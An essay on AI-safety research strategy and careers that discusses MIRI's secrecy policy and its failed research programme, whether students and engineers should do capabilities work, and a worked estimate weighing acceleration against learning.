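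Soares later said he was not confident that any of his ideas would work. He thought there was some chance he could come up with ideas that could speed up capabilities if he tried, but noted that most ideas fail. That is a more modest belief than the one Kwa described. A small chance of great harm can justify some secrecy, but how much depends on the secrecy's downsides, which were large for this team.

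The team could share its own ideas freely but needed permission from Soares to share his, and the two were hard to separate. If Soares suggested an unusual way to look at a problem and a team member used it to reach a conclusion, it was unclear who owned the conclusion. Before telling anyone outside, the team would have needed a long discussion about which ideas had come from which. Kwa said that this "really disincentivized us from sharing anything". Soares said afterwards that he had intended a looser arrangement in which team members owed confidentiality to Vivek Hebbar, who led the group, and could rely on Hebbar's judgement. He added that this may never have reached the rest of the team. Some of them may therefore have followed a stricter rule than he intended.

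Soares also kept many of his more specific ideas from the team because they were close to insights about capabilities. He thought that good researchers could manage without them, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. Kwa thought full access would have helped, but he was not sure it would have made the project succeed. Former MIRI employees had complained of having to build one piece of a project without knowing what it was for. Kwa had heard such complaints, but his own team's difficulty was that nobody gave it a piece to build, so it had to find its own problem.

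The clearest harm came from hearing criticism too late. Near the end of the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had known about them. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to other computer scientists' ideas to make easy discoveries likely. Months of a researcher's time is a significant loss in a field this small, and one earlier conversation could have prevented it.

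Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, disagreed. He found the security requirements "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in a few months there than in any other part of his life. But he agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and he thought communication problems between Soares and the team had slowed it by about half. Peter Barnett said his view was between Gillen's and Kwa's. Soares said he had been reluctant to mentor the team and had agreed to do so in a limited way as a compromise. All of them described problems that had little to do with secrecy, including inexperience and long gaps between meetings. Openness alone probably would not have made the project succeed, though it might have ended it sooner.

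### What became of the secret research

By the time Kwa arrived, MIRI had given up on the programme that the 2018 policy was mainly meant to protect. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes him and adds that MIRI was looking for plans that might still have a chance. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said more gently that it had made less concrete progress than it expected and would scale the work back.

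That same year, the institute still published *Cartesian Frames* by Scott Garrabrant and *Infra-Bayesianism* by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, both mathematical work on how agents reason about the world, and Evan Hubinger's survey of eleven proposals for building safe AI. It had continued its older theoretical research alongside the secret programme. To many people, though, it seemed to have gone silent. In the 2021 argument over Taylor's post, someone defended MIRI against the charge of being an advocacy group by saying it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years".

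In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the institute's older, mostly public theoretical work a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee said a later research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated that push to 2020 and 2021, so it may have been a successor to the programme of 2017. The later work was also more ambitious and probably harder, so the difference in results may not come from whether MIRI published. The employee also judged the older work by its influence, which private work had no chance to gain.

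MIRI's next change of strategy came more from despair about alignment than from doubts about secrecy. Malo Bourgon, who had taken over as chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI turned to policy and public communication. Gretta Duleba wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) that the new aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. A member of the communications team told Roko, a forum user, that MIRI now had a team working on technical AI governance, did some work in Washington, and did much less alignment research than before. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the employee who had called the later research a failure considered a clear success.

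The new strategy almost reversed MIRI's position of 2018, when Soares wrote that its research "really genuinely" did not mean outreach. He thought that most people worried about AGI were already working on some kind of outreach, and that MIRI was better suited to research. By 2024 MIRI had lost hope in the research. It could still keep technical ideas private while campaigning in public, so the new strategy does not show that the old secrecy was a mistake, though MIRI had far fewer results left to protect.

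### Whether the secrecy was justified

No public evidence shows that the policy delayed AI. Good evidence would be a dated MIRI document containing an idea that another group later published and that made AI more capable. Even then, the delay would be at most the time between the document and the publication, and less if nobody would have read MIRI's version or known how to use it. A commenter on Taylor's post gave a modest example of how hard such a delay is to estimate. In about 2014 they realised that methods for altering images might also work on music, and the first similar paper that they knew of came out in 2018. Posting the idea might have brought the work forward by up to four years, or it might have interested nobody.

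Indirect evidence suggests that MIRI's secrecy made little difference. AI companies had shown hardly any interest in the theory it published before 2018. They later made enormous progress with deep learning, the approach MIRI hoped to replace, and Soares expected leaks to matter least in that situation. He could not have known in 2018 that deep learning would advance so far. The failure of MIRI's research programme is weaker evidence that secrecy was unnecessary than it looks, because an idea that is useless for making AI safe can still help make it more capable.

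Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the ideas. In the comments on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, Steven Byrnes said he could not tell who was right because he did not know MIRI's secrets. He added that the unpublished ideas might not count as alignment research, which would make withholding them less of a loss to the field. MIRI's staff could see the ideas but could still misjudge them, because people who have worked on something for years tend to think it important, and secrecy keeps away the critics most likely to tell them otherwise.

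Byrnes also gave a good argument for holding some ideas back. Suppose a researcher has an idea that will be very important if it is true, and that other people are bound to discover on the way to AGI. The researcher can keep thinking about it privately and discuss it openly once someone else has published it. Waiting works best for a specific technique whose main use is to make AI more capable. It works less well for a theory that other safety researchers need years to develop, because waiting leaves them less time. It works worst for a general way of thinking, because others might never publish it in a recognisable form.

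The drawbacks are easier to see than the benefits, though not all of those that Soares predicted came about. MIRI does not seem to have been short of money, since it described its finances as good in December 2020 and held no fundraiser that winter. Recruitment went reasonably well at first. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the institute had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. It might have found more people, or better suited ones, if candidates could have read the research first. The damage to criticism and collaboration is better documented, and it affected more than Kwa's team. One commenter, who thought people should be free to accept MIRI's terms, had heard that its confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing for some people in important ways".

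However, MIRI's secrecy mostly affected the people who chose to work there, and its research probably did little harm. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that MIRI's attempt to solve alignment had not made the world's situation significantly worse, unlike Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI. The commenter also asked whether anyone would have preferred that no competent, well-funded team had made a sustained attempt. This is a fair defence of the research, but an open attempt might also have done no harm, and others could have learned more from its failure.

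The policy was easier to defend in 2018 than it was by 2022. In 2018 MIRI had a new programme, did not know where it would lead, and had some reason to think that its researchers worked better in private. It made sense to hold back particular results until someone had thought about them, but much less sense to discourage a post about timelines or to let a struggling team go most of a year without serious outside criticism. Kwa suggested that a team should instead work openly until it starts to get impressive results and only then go private, since a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive all at once. The risk is that the team will recognise a dangerous result only after it has described most of the steps. Even while keeping its work private, MIRI could have let a few careful critics read the research years earlier without any of it reaching OpenAI, because the 2018 rule allowed it to share work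 in confidence with people it trusted.

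## How cautious a student should be

MIRI's researchers had some chance of finding something dangerous. Most people who worry about speeding up AI have far less chance of doing so, and many of them are students. A common way into AI research is a doctorate in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. A doctoral student has to produce original work, and supervisors and reviewers often want it to make some system perform better. A student who fears AI may therefore have to either do capabilities research or give up the degree.

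### Learning before contributing

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, advised students to get into a good graduate school, study whatever would help them understand AI safety, and not worry early on about whether they were contributing to it. His advice comes from an email that a correspondent published in 2018 as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) A student's first results are valuable mainly because they fill gaps in the student's own understanding, and Critch thought that was reason enough to pursue them. He wanted students to start thinking about the social impact of their results once they were ready to produce real advances.

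He gave different advice to people who advise students. He disliked the practice of telling people who care about safety to go into capabilities research, unless they were very junior and using it to build skills. He mainly feared that these people would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was "relevant to safety". AI companies would then fill up with people who seemed to care about the danger while hardly anyone worked on it, and the world would seem safer than it was. He said explicitly that acceleration was not his main reason.

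Critch had seen this happen in other fields. He knew environmentalists who told themselves they were working on climate change by studying the roots of a fairly arbitrary tree species. When he asked how the research would help, they said it seemed relevant somehow, or described a long chain of possible effects. He had more respect for climate scientists who had roughly estimated their own chance of discovering a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. He was happy for society to pay people to study tree roots if they didn't call it climate work.

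Speeding up AI comes into Critch's argument indirectly. He thought that "just standing nearby" while others build dangerous technology does not make it safer, and that people who believe it does may found new AI companies so they can stand nearby. More companies make the race worse. But very few students are about to found a company, and Critch told those considering a career in AI research that he did not want to discourage them from capabilities work.

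This advice should help an anxious student, who no longer has to show that every paper reduces the risk from AI. "This will teach me something" is a good enough reason, and it is usually true. The difficulty comes later, when the student has to notice that the learning phase is over. Critch's worry about self-deception also applies here, since people who have spent five years not thinking about the effects of their papers may find it convenient to keep feeling like beginners.

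One commenter doubted that capabilities and safety research were as easy to tell apart as Critch made them sound. The commenter's example was getting AI systems to learn from less data, which is ordinary capabilities research and which the commenter did not think was on any safety agenda. But if a system needs a huge number of examples to learn what people value, developers in a race may cut corners. The commenter could not decide whether safety researchers should work on the problem. A student has less need to decide, since the skills would be useful either way.

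### One candidate's effect on timelines

In the 2023 essay, 307th mocked the idea of giving up a doctorate in AI to avoid publishing a paper. 307th may have had a real person in mind. Between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 307th commented on a post about Soares's view of the AI companies and described someone on Astral Codex Ten who was considering a doctorate in machine learning and worried about having to do capabilities research. Another reader had told this person to at least make sure the research wasn't particularly important.

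307th thought this was bad advice because students who spend years holding back from thinking deeply about AI will learn much less, at the age when learning helps them most. Their restraint would also barely delay AI, since DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain, Nvidia, the Chinese government and universities worldwide were advancing the field, and computers were improving. 307th guessed that OpenAI's withdrawal would change the arrival date by "a small but real amount", and that a bright PhD student's would change it by "about zero".

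The argument about learning came from experience. While studying deep learning, 307th kept having ideas that seemed likely to improve it. Most of them failed, were already known, or turned out to be more complicated than they looked, but 307th learned a great deal by trying them. Someone too afraid to try such ideas would understand AI less well and would also become more frightened of it, because a person with many untested ideas for improving AI can easily believe that AGI is close.

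307th therefore wanted beginners to go beyond reading about other people's results and try to beat the best known one on something like a set of Atari games, a standard test for AI systems that learn by trial and error. 307th even thought Yudkowsky would get better at alignment, and less pessimistic, if he spent six months trying to make an AI good at Atari.

A commenter thought 307th was arguing against a position that hardly anyone held. In the commenter's view, capabilities work meant advancing the state of the art, and most machine learning research does not do that, let alone studying. The commenter had spent six months on reinforcement learning and transformers, the design behind modern language models, without producing anything that could have shortened timelines.

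Another commenter accepted much of 307th's advice but objected to the phrase "about zero". The commenter argued that most individuals' expected effect on anything important, including solving alignment, is close to zero. If a tiny effect were a reason to ignore the harm a student might do, it would also be a reason to ignore the good. The only useful comparison is between the expected gains and harms of doing the doctorate, or of doing one kind of doctorate rather than another. The commenter added that "even if your net impact is small, you can still choose" its size and direction.

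This is correct, and it removes one of 307th's arguments, but it does not weaken the conclusion much. 307th had also said that the student would learn a lot, and a small benefit can still be much larger than a small harm. The commenter who replied also did not think most doctorates in machine learning were dangerous. Before GPT, many language researchers spent their time adapting small neural networks to particular tasks, and larger general models soon made that work obsolete. The commenter was willing to bet that much recent research on understanding video would become obsolete too.

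The two also agreed that a student should not publish a dangerous result. The reply suggested putting it in a filing cabinet and walking away. This lets a student try things without deciding in advance which might matter, but it is harder than it sounds. Information leaks out over time, so unpublished work can still speed AI up, though probably by much less. A supervisor or co-author who knows about the result may want to publish it. Doctoral students also need publications, so the reply advised against deliberately seeking out research on the most direct route to AGI in any job where people must publish to advance. It suggested reproducing existing results or testing how robust they are instead.

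Those projects teach a student something, though perhaps less than 307th's would. A researcher who worked on image models as an undergraduate and later on language models found that very little carried over apart from general skills such as programming and fixing broken models. A student who picks a topic because nobody at the frontier will ever need it may also learn little about the frontier.

### Why caution should grow with seniority

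307th thought that some people should consider timelines, and agreed in the same discussion that some of those at the cutting edge, such as people at OpenAI, should switch to alignment, partly because OpenAI was likely to advance capabilities significantly. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, 307th's 2023 essay, largely leaves out this distinction between people at the cutting edge and everyone else, but the commenter who sided with Byrnes stated it as a general view. The commenter thought that some people in the alignment community had clearly shortened timelines by a lot, but that it was also possible to take this worry too far. The commenter suspected that beginners have little reason to fear contributing to capabilities by accident, and could "end up paralysed" if they did, but that people should take more care as they advance.

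This view can be called graduated caution. The commenter gave no argument for it, but it follows fairly directly from four quantities that tend to change over a career. Let p be the chance that a year of someone's work produces a real advance in capabilities. Let d be the reach of that advance, meaning the number of days by which it would bring AI forward if nobody else were going to make it. Let r be replaceability, the share of those days that other people would have supplied anyway. The expected acceleration is then

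p × d × (1 − r)

The fourth quantity, V, is the value of the extra skills a person gains by choosing projects for what they teach rather than for being harmless. If learning is the only reason to take the riskier projects, caution is worth it when the expected harm from speeding up AI is greater than V.

The chance of a real advance rises with experience. *How to get good at something useful*, from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, reports that expert researchers tend to peak somewhere between 30 and 60, when they produce several times as many important works a year as they did at 25. Equipment also matters. Someone in the discussion with 307th suggested measuring progress in "research points" instead of hours, because an hour from a very effective researcher at a rich company is worth vastly more than an hour from a graduate student with few computers.

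Reach grows with seniority because senior people have bigger audiences and can tell others what to work on. A student's paper may have a few dozen readers, while a research lead can turn a promising result into next year's project for a whole team. Senior people are also usually harder to replace. If a student turns down a place on a doctoral programme, the university offers it to someone else, but a company may struggle to find another person with the lead's judgement and authority. People don't become steadily harder to replace as they advance, though, since a large AI company can replace most of its experienced engineers.

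Beginners gain more from learning, because they have more to learn and more years in which to use it. *The career and the community* (2019), an essay on careers in effective altruism, suggests that someone who has built up real expertise could be over ten times as valuable in a job that does good directly as they were when they graduated. The essay describes this guess as very uncertain, and the guess covers many kinds of work besides AI.

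Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people of equal ability work on AI safety, so each contributes about nine hours of the whole field's progress in a year. Suppose also that the world loses one day of that progress for each day AI is brought forward. A student can then measure both acceleration and learning in hours of the safety field's progress.

| | Doctoral student | Experienced engineer | Research lead |
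|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real advance in a year (p) | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| Days gained if nobody else would make it (d) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Share that others would not supply (1 − r) | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Expected acceleration | 7 minutes | 2.4 hours | 2 days |
| Lasting gain in productivity from freer learning | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Value of that gain over ten years of safety work (V) | 4.4 hours | 1.8 hours | 26 minutes |

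The student should choose projects for what they teach, because the value of the learning is more than thirty times the harm from acceleration. For the engineer, the two are close, so the details of the project matter, and Byrnes's habit of weighing each case makes most sense here. The lead cannot justify the year's work by what it teaches. The work would have to produce a safety benefit worth more than five years of an average safety researcher's time.

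The lead's chance of an advance is forty times the student's, but the expected acceleration is four hundred times as large because the two also differ in reach and replaceability. People whose influence grows in several ways at once can therefore become much more dangerous without noticing a dramatic change in their daily work.

Different assumptions would change who needs to be careful. A lost day may matter much more than a day of safety research, since governments lose it too. If it matters ten times as much, the student's work still does far more good than harm, but the engineer should be careful. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the example can only show why a student and a research lead might sensibly follow different rules, and which assumptions the difference depends on.

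Thomas Kwa, who spent a year on the MIRI team that Soares mentored, once reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He estimated that about ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on alignment, so one more person made about a tenth as much difference to capabilities. A year of capabilities work would therefore undo only about 10 percent of the good done by a year of alignment work. He suspected that capabilities work, preferably on applications of AI, was the best choice for most junior people who wanted to do something technical about the risk, because safety research had too few mentors and too little money for everyone who wanted to enter it. Kwa made an exception for unusually harmful jobs and for companies with bad safety cultures that were explicitly trying to build AGI. A critic accepted the arithmetic but thought it might leave out important factors, and told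 junior people who could do alignment research to do it.

### Many students at once

An obvious worry is that thousands of people can each tell themselves that seven minutes do not matter. The post that 307th was replying to made this point, on the grounds that small individual decisions not to speed AI up all add to the time humanity has to prepare.

Small speedups from many students do add up, but so does what the students learn. If 1,000 worried students follow the example, they bring AI forward by about five days for each year they spend on such research. If they all go into safety afterwards, what they learn in that year is worth about 180 days of the field's progress. The ratio is the same as for one student. In practice, 1,000 newcomers would get in each other's way and run short of mentors, so the benefit would be smaller, but it would have to fall from about 180 days to five before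 the speedup cancelled it out.

Mass withdrawal by established researchers could delay AI in a way that students turning down doctorates could not. 307th's essay didn't estimate the delay, but in the earlier discussion 307th thought timelines would lengthen by about 5 to 10 percent if the most worried 20 percent of capabilities researchers all moved to alignment. The effect is smaller than 20 percent because each extra researcher adds less than the last, and because better computers drive about half of the progress. If AGI were ten years away, the delay would be six months to a year. 307th thought this too small to justify leaving AI research to people who ignore the risk, but many people who worry about AI would welcome an extra year.

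A weaker assumption in the calculation for the 1,000 students is that all of them move into safety after learning on capabilities projects. If only one in ten does, the learning is worth about 18 days instead of 180, and if fewer than about one in forty does, the projects do more harm than good.

### Habits and loyalties

Some people doubt that they will, because years in a field change a person's friends, income and idea of what counts as good work. A critic of Kwa's advice gave this as the main reason for disagreeing, arguing that people underestimate how much their immediate surroundings change their beliefs and that few can resist this influence by reasoning carefully.

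The evidence offered is slight, because it rests largely on one person's opinion of adverts. In a thread on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a commenter called Linch recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google. Kwa's critic told a very similar story about an acquaintance, who may well have been Linch. The story is believable, and many people could tell one like it. Linch later grew cynical again, slowly returning close to the original view, but only because Linch had left Google.

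A university is probably a milder influence than a company, because it does not usually give doctoral students shares in a business that profits from faster AI, and they can often change topic or supervisor. But academic machine learning rewards beating other people's benchmark scores, and someone who has done that successfully for five years will probably want to continue. A well-paid job offer at the end makes changing direction even harder.

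A student can follow Critch's rule of describing the work honestly, as training, and never as a contribution to safety unless there is a real argument that it is one. Someone who has said for years that "this is how I'm learning" will find it awkward to keep saying so as a senior researcher. It also helps to spend some time with people who work on safety, and to decide at the start what the training is for and roughly when it should end, because a date set early is hard to fudge years later.

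The danger of drift is a good reason to choose carefully where to learn and to be wary of the companies Kwa excluded. But it is a poor reason to avoid capabilities projects during a doctorate, because a student who avoids them will still work alongside the same colleagues and pick up many of the same habits.

### Exceptional students

Graduated caution uses seniority as a rough proxy for influence, which works badly for some people. Suppose an unusually gifted student has a 20 percent chance of making an advance in a year that would speed up AI by ten days, and others would produce only half of that speedup without the student. The expected acceleration is one day, compared with 4.4 hours of learning, so this student should be more careful than the engineer.

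People who achieve a great deal while young are rare. The guide from 80,000 Hours says that stories about Mozart or Mark Zuckerberg interest us because they are exceptions. It adds that people peak earlier in more conceptual fields and later in experimental ones. A young theorist might therefore need to start being careful sooner than a young engineer whose results depend on large experiments and years of practice.

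The larger problem is that far more students will think they are exceptional than actually are. The person who replied to 307th noted that most of the ideas people have when they start machine learning are doomed, partly because newcomers to any field are overconfident and partly because so many results in this one are counterintuitive. An anxious student's feeling that an idea is enormously important is therefore weak evidence that it is. Better evidence would be that the idea works when tested, that it surprises an experienced researcher, or that people at AI companies already use the student's earlier work. For most students, a few weeks of testing will show that the idea fails.

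A student who does have a result that could be risky to publish also has a strong career reason to publish it. 80,000 Hours' *Are our most engaged readers overweighting career capital?* argues that people gain really valuable career capital, meaning skills, reputation and contacts, largely by doing exceptional things, because those are what others mention when they recommend someone. A student who withholds the best result of a doctorate may therefore give up much of what the doctorate was for. The student would be wise to consult someone trusted and experienced before deciding whether to publish, preferably before the supervisor commits to presenting the result at a conference.

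### When AI may arrive before graduation

Learning first makes sense only if there will be time to use what one learns. A student who took Critch's 2018 advice and started a doctorate that autumn would probably have finished in 2023 or 2024, when AI companies were growing quickly. 307th also assumed there was plenty of time when advising the doctoral student, because AGI still seemed a long way off and ChatGPT had been much worse than 307th expected. Kwa assumed that seriously dangerous AGI was at least six years away and told juniors to concentrate on building skills "until your timelines shorten".

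Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes AI safety researchers whose timelines to human-level AI are shrinking. This could matter to a student who applies for a doctorate this winter, starts in the autumn of 2027 and finishes around 2032. If, hypothetically, AI able to replace the best human researchers arrived at the end of 2027, the student would barely have chosen a topic before AI could do the research better.

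If such AI instead arrives in 2040, the same student would have about eight years after graduating to use the training.

In the worked example, each year of use makes the student's freer learning worth about 26 minutes, so it offsets seven minutes of acceleration in a little over three months. Over eight years, it would be worth about three and a half hours. A student who thinks the two dates equally likely, and expects no benefit if the earlier one is right, can still expect about 1 hour 45 minutes. Short timelines reduce the value of learning, but they have to be very short before a typical student should turn down a useful project for fear of speeding AI up.

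They matter much more to the decision to start a five-year doctorate. The same 80,000 Hours article on career capital compares two hypothetical options, one offering twice as much career capital and the other ten times as much immediate impact. The second is probably better, even if career capital is somewhat more important in general. A student with an offer of useful safety work today may be in that situation, and the less time there is before powerful AI, the stronger the case for accepting the offer.

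People disagree about whether late training would still be useful once AI can do most research. Kwa expected safety work to be most valuable in the final period before dangerous AI, which favours training for it. The critic who told juniors to get on with alignment thought the outcome would be largely settled by then, because companies would have to rely on whatever methods people had already worked out. Another person replied that people will still have to apply those methods, and that even automated safety research will need many people to supervise it. If that is right, practical experience with current AI systems may be more useful to students than a finished thesis.

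Students can also rush too much. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said in the Transformer article that people who expect AGI within two years may feel that "We can't be standing around writing." But writing a paper is one of the main ways a beginner finds out what is wrong with an idea. Someone who skips it to save time may get the most useful criticism late, as Kwa's team at MIRI did near the end of its project.

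A student can plan for more than one AI timeline. AI may take longer than the most worried people expect, and a slowdown by governments or companies would also give students more time. A sensible plan would be to start a safety project now, apply for the doctorate anyway, and decide next autumn whether to take it up.

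## Whether to take a job that advances AI

Someone with a job offer from OpenAI or Anthropic has to decide now how to use their skills, while a student can put that decision off for years. These companies are among the best places to learn about AI, and they pay very well, but most of their jobs help build more capable systems.

For *Anonymous advice* (2023), the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it considered best informed whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. It chose people it knew had a range of views. Eleven answered, and it published their replies without names. The survey was online by June 2023, when 80,000 Hours cited it in its job advice. At least one answer was probably written before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, because the writer mentions the safety work that OpenAI "will have done" on it.

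Eleven answers are too few to show how common each view was, and readers cannot tell which experts worked at AI companies. But the experts explained their reasoning, and people still use most of the same arguments.

### How much harm one employee does

Several experts thought that one more employee would do little harm. One pointed out that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021. Even if they produced all the world's AI progress in equal shares, one more person would speed it up by only 1/6,000, bringing AI forward by about an hour and a half for each year of work. The expert thought the safety benefits were probably much larger, since that person might later lead a new area of safety research or influence a company's decisions. Another expert complained that effective altruists "generally overfocus on the badness of speeding capabilities".

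The figure of 1/6,000 is probably too low for a job at a leading company, because most people at NeurIPS were not building the most capable models. If, say, 500 people did the work that mattered, one more would bring AI forward by about 17 hours a year. An exceptional person could do far more. Shovelain and McKernon quoted an anonymous expert on this point, one of the eleven, who argued that very talented people have double the impact if they choose safety, because they speed up safety research and capabilities research loses their help.

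Other experts thought the harm outweighed almost any side benefit. One wrote that the main effect of capabilities work was "to hasten the destruction of everything", and that this mattered far more than any good influence an employee might have on colleagues. Like Soares in his toy model, this expert thought some safety problems take years however many people work on them, and doubted that having an AGI to study would save enough time. If studying an AGI cut a 20-year problem to 10 years, but humanity survived only five years after building it, researchers could solve only half the problem in that time. They would still need 10 years beforehand to solve the other half. The expert also thought conscientious people could influence the culture by all refusing capabilities work, and that each one who accepted it weakened the effect.

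The harshest of the eleven experts compared AI companies to people pulling in an asteroid in the hope of a profit, and told readers to make sure they were not contributing to humanity's destruction "or don't work". But even this expert did not want people to avoid AI altogether, noting that there were AI jobs everywhere and advising people to find a company that would not push the frontier, publish its methods or excite others into joining the field.

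The two sides disagree mostly about how much losing time matters. None of the strict experts claimed that an ordinary engineer would speed AI up by much. The expert who counted conference authors did not believe that shortening timelines at that point reduced safety much. Someone who thinks every day matters a lot can accept the 1/6,000 figure and still refuse the job.

### What the work is and who sees it

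One expert thought the label "capabilities" was almost useless for judging a project. They worried most about work on likely bottlenecks to AGI, such as making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, and thought publishing such work was probably harmful, "but not obviously so". Getting an existing model to follow instructions also makes it more useful, but it hardly improves the model's understanding of the world, which many people see as a main source of the danger. The expert also saw a possible benefit in companies spending more on AI early. Companies would then have less money to suddenly pour in later (a smaller "spending overhang"), so the world might have longer to study systems close to AGI.

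The resulting advice was that people should avoid bottleneck work, even if they would learn a lot from it, unless it clearly helps alignment or they can carefully limit the harm. If a safety project also touches a bottleneck, they should discuss it with others first, and will usually find it worth doing. Theory and practical applications need less scrutiny.

A job applicant can use this advice by asking what a team works on. Publication is harder to control, since employees rarely decide what their company releases. The bluntest expert suggested getting a clear statement that the research would stay closed. The expert with the 20-year example doubted such promises and expected that teams planning to go private "when it matters" would already have published enough clues to reveal their ideas.

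Another expert cared most about whether the first few companies to build very powerful AI would trust each other enough to agree on rules. The expert thought that someone who could improve that trust would probably do good by working on capabilities at a large company. Even a 1 percent reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it would, the expert said, be a significant contribution. Nobody can measure such a change, and a junior engineer has almost no effect on relations between companies. The expert told people who could not judge their own effect to stay out of capabilities research, which seems to rule out nearly everyone.

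### Learning and influence

The expert who had worried about bottlenecks wrote "Students: don't sweat it", reasoning that the vast majority of student projects end up not mattering very much. Another expert was similarly tolerant of people taking technical jobs at AI companies early in their careers, because the skills they gained would probably do more good than their work did harm, even on fairly pessimistic views of capabilities research. This expert made an exception for certain jobs, usually senior ones, such as raising money for an AI company or creating hype about its results. These jobs can speed AI up a great deal and teach little that is useful in safety work.

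One reply complicates the view that caution should grow with seniority. Its author favoured capabilities jobs for people who wanted to learn, provided they took precautions against being changed by the job. For people who wanted to lobby for safety from the inside, the author favoured only "very senior" jobs. Lobbying requires enough authority to make up for the harm of the work, whereas a junior employee can learn without any influence.

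Neither learning nor future influence is a very strong reason to stay in such a job in the middle of a career. An engineer may join to learn, find after three years that they are learning less, and stay in the hope of becoming influential later. By then, a good salary and many friends at the company may also make it hard to leave.

### Value drift

The experts warned mainly that such people might undergo value drift, a gradual change in values or beliefs caused by their surroundings rather than by good arguments. The person who gave the advice about learning and lobbying described how this might happen. Someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to gain skills, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to appreciate the systems they build. Eventually the newcomer agrees that the risk is overblown, despite having heard no argument for this that they would have accepted at the start.

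Another expert had noticed that people at capabilities companies tended to think alignment would be fairly easy, and guessed that wishful thinking and conformity explained much of this. Some of it may be because people who expect alignment to be easy are more willing to take the jobs. Both experts wanted employees to keep in touch with people who worry about AI, and one suggested spending part of a career inside the companies and part outside. A third expert told employees to spend about 95 percent of their time doing the job well, since managers listen more to good performers, and the rest questioning what the company was doing. They should also make sure they could afford to leave.

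Recent evidence from Anthropic does not quite match the warning. Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reported his view that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two colleagues backed up parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

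If Marks is right, years at these companies do not usually stop people from believing in the risk. The experts may have been watching for the wrong change, since a person can go on believing that AI might kill everyone while what they are willing to do about it gradually changes. Keeping worried friends protects less against this than against losing the belief, especially if the friends work at the same company.

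### How the job advice has changed

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours leaned towards the more relaxed experts. It thought advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many jobs doing so, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) became stricter when it was revised in August 2024, and the stricter advice still stood in 2026. The revised version says that the vast majority of jobs at the leading companies, including sales, design, human resources and operations as well as building models, mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress. It advises readers to avoid all of these jobs unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it. The main exceptions are jobs that directly reduce the risk, such as safety research, some policy work, and security to stop people stealing models.

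When announcing the revision, Koehler (2024) wrote that events of the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, and he had regained control after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff had then resigned, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI had reportedly not given their team the computing power it had publicly promised. The company had also used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. These events affect how far a worried person can trust the company to use the work well, but not how much one engineer speeds up AI.

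80,000 Hours still allows for learning in its advice, and calls these companies one of the best places to gain skills and contacts. But it is now wary of the argument from conference authors, which it quotes in a note, because people could use the same reasoning to excuse unethical jobs.

Some advisers go further. One says that several promising software engineers have asked about working at a leading AI company, and that the answer is always no. The adviser used to think the jobs were good training until a colleague pointed out how hard they are to get. Anyone who can get a research job there can probably already do good research elsewhere, and the companies offer little mentoring. The adviser also doubts that a new employee could blow the whistle, because the companies will show their most sensitive work only to senior staff, and an employee who speaks out once is unlikely to get a second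 chance.

The point about hiring weakens the 2023 advice to join for the skills. There is still a reason to join a safety team, because even an experienced researcher may need models and computers that outsiders lack. When someone asked about AI jobs elsewhere, the adviser said the warning was mainly about work that brings superintelligence closer. An engineer at a company that makes customer service software has little to worry about by that standard.

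### The charge against Anthropic's founders

For people who take the risk seriously, the hardest case is usually Anthropic, because its founders say they take it seriously too. In September 2025 a critic on LessWrong accused them of acting as "moderate accelerationists". Several of them had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. The critic argued that hardly anyone else was ready to build language models on that scale, and guessed that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Anthropic had then competed with OpenAI on capabilities. The critic thought no later safety work could make up for this.

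An early investor in Anthropic replied that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and that a world without the investment did not look obviously better. The investor accepted that the criticism was fair on one view of rational choice, in which people should decide as if they were also deciding for others who reason as they do. An employee who joined in 2021 said that many of the factual claims were wrong but did not go through them.

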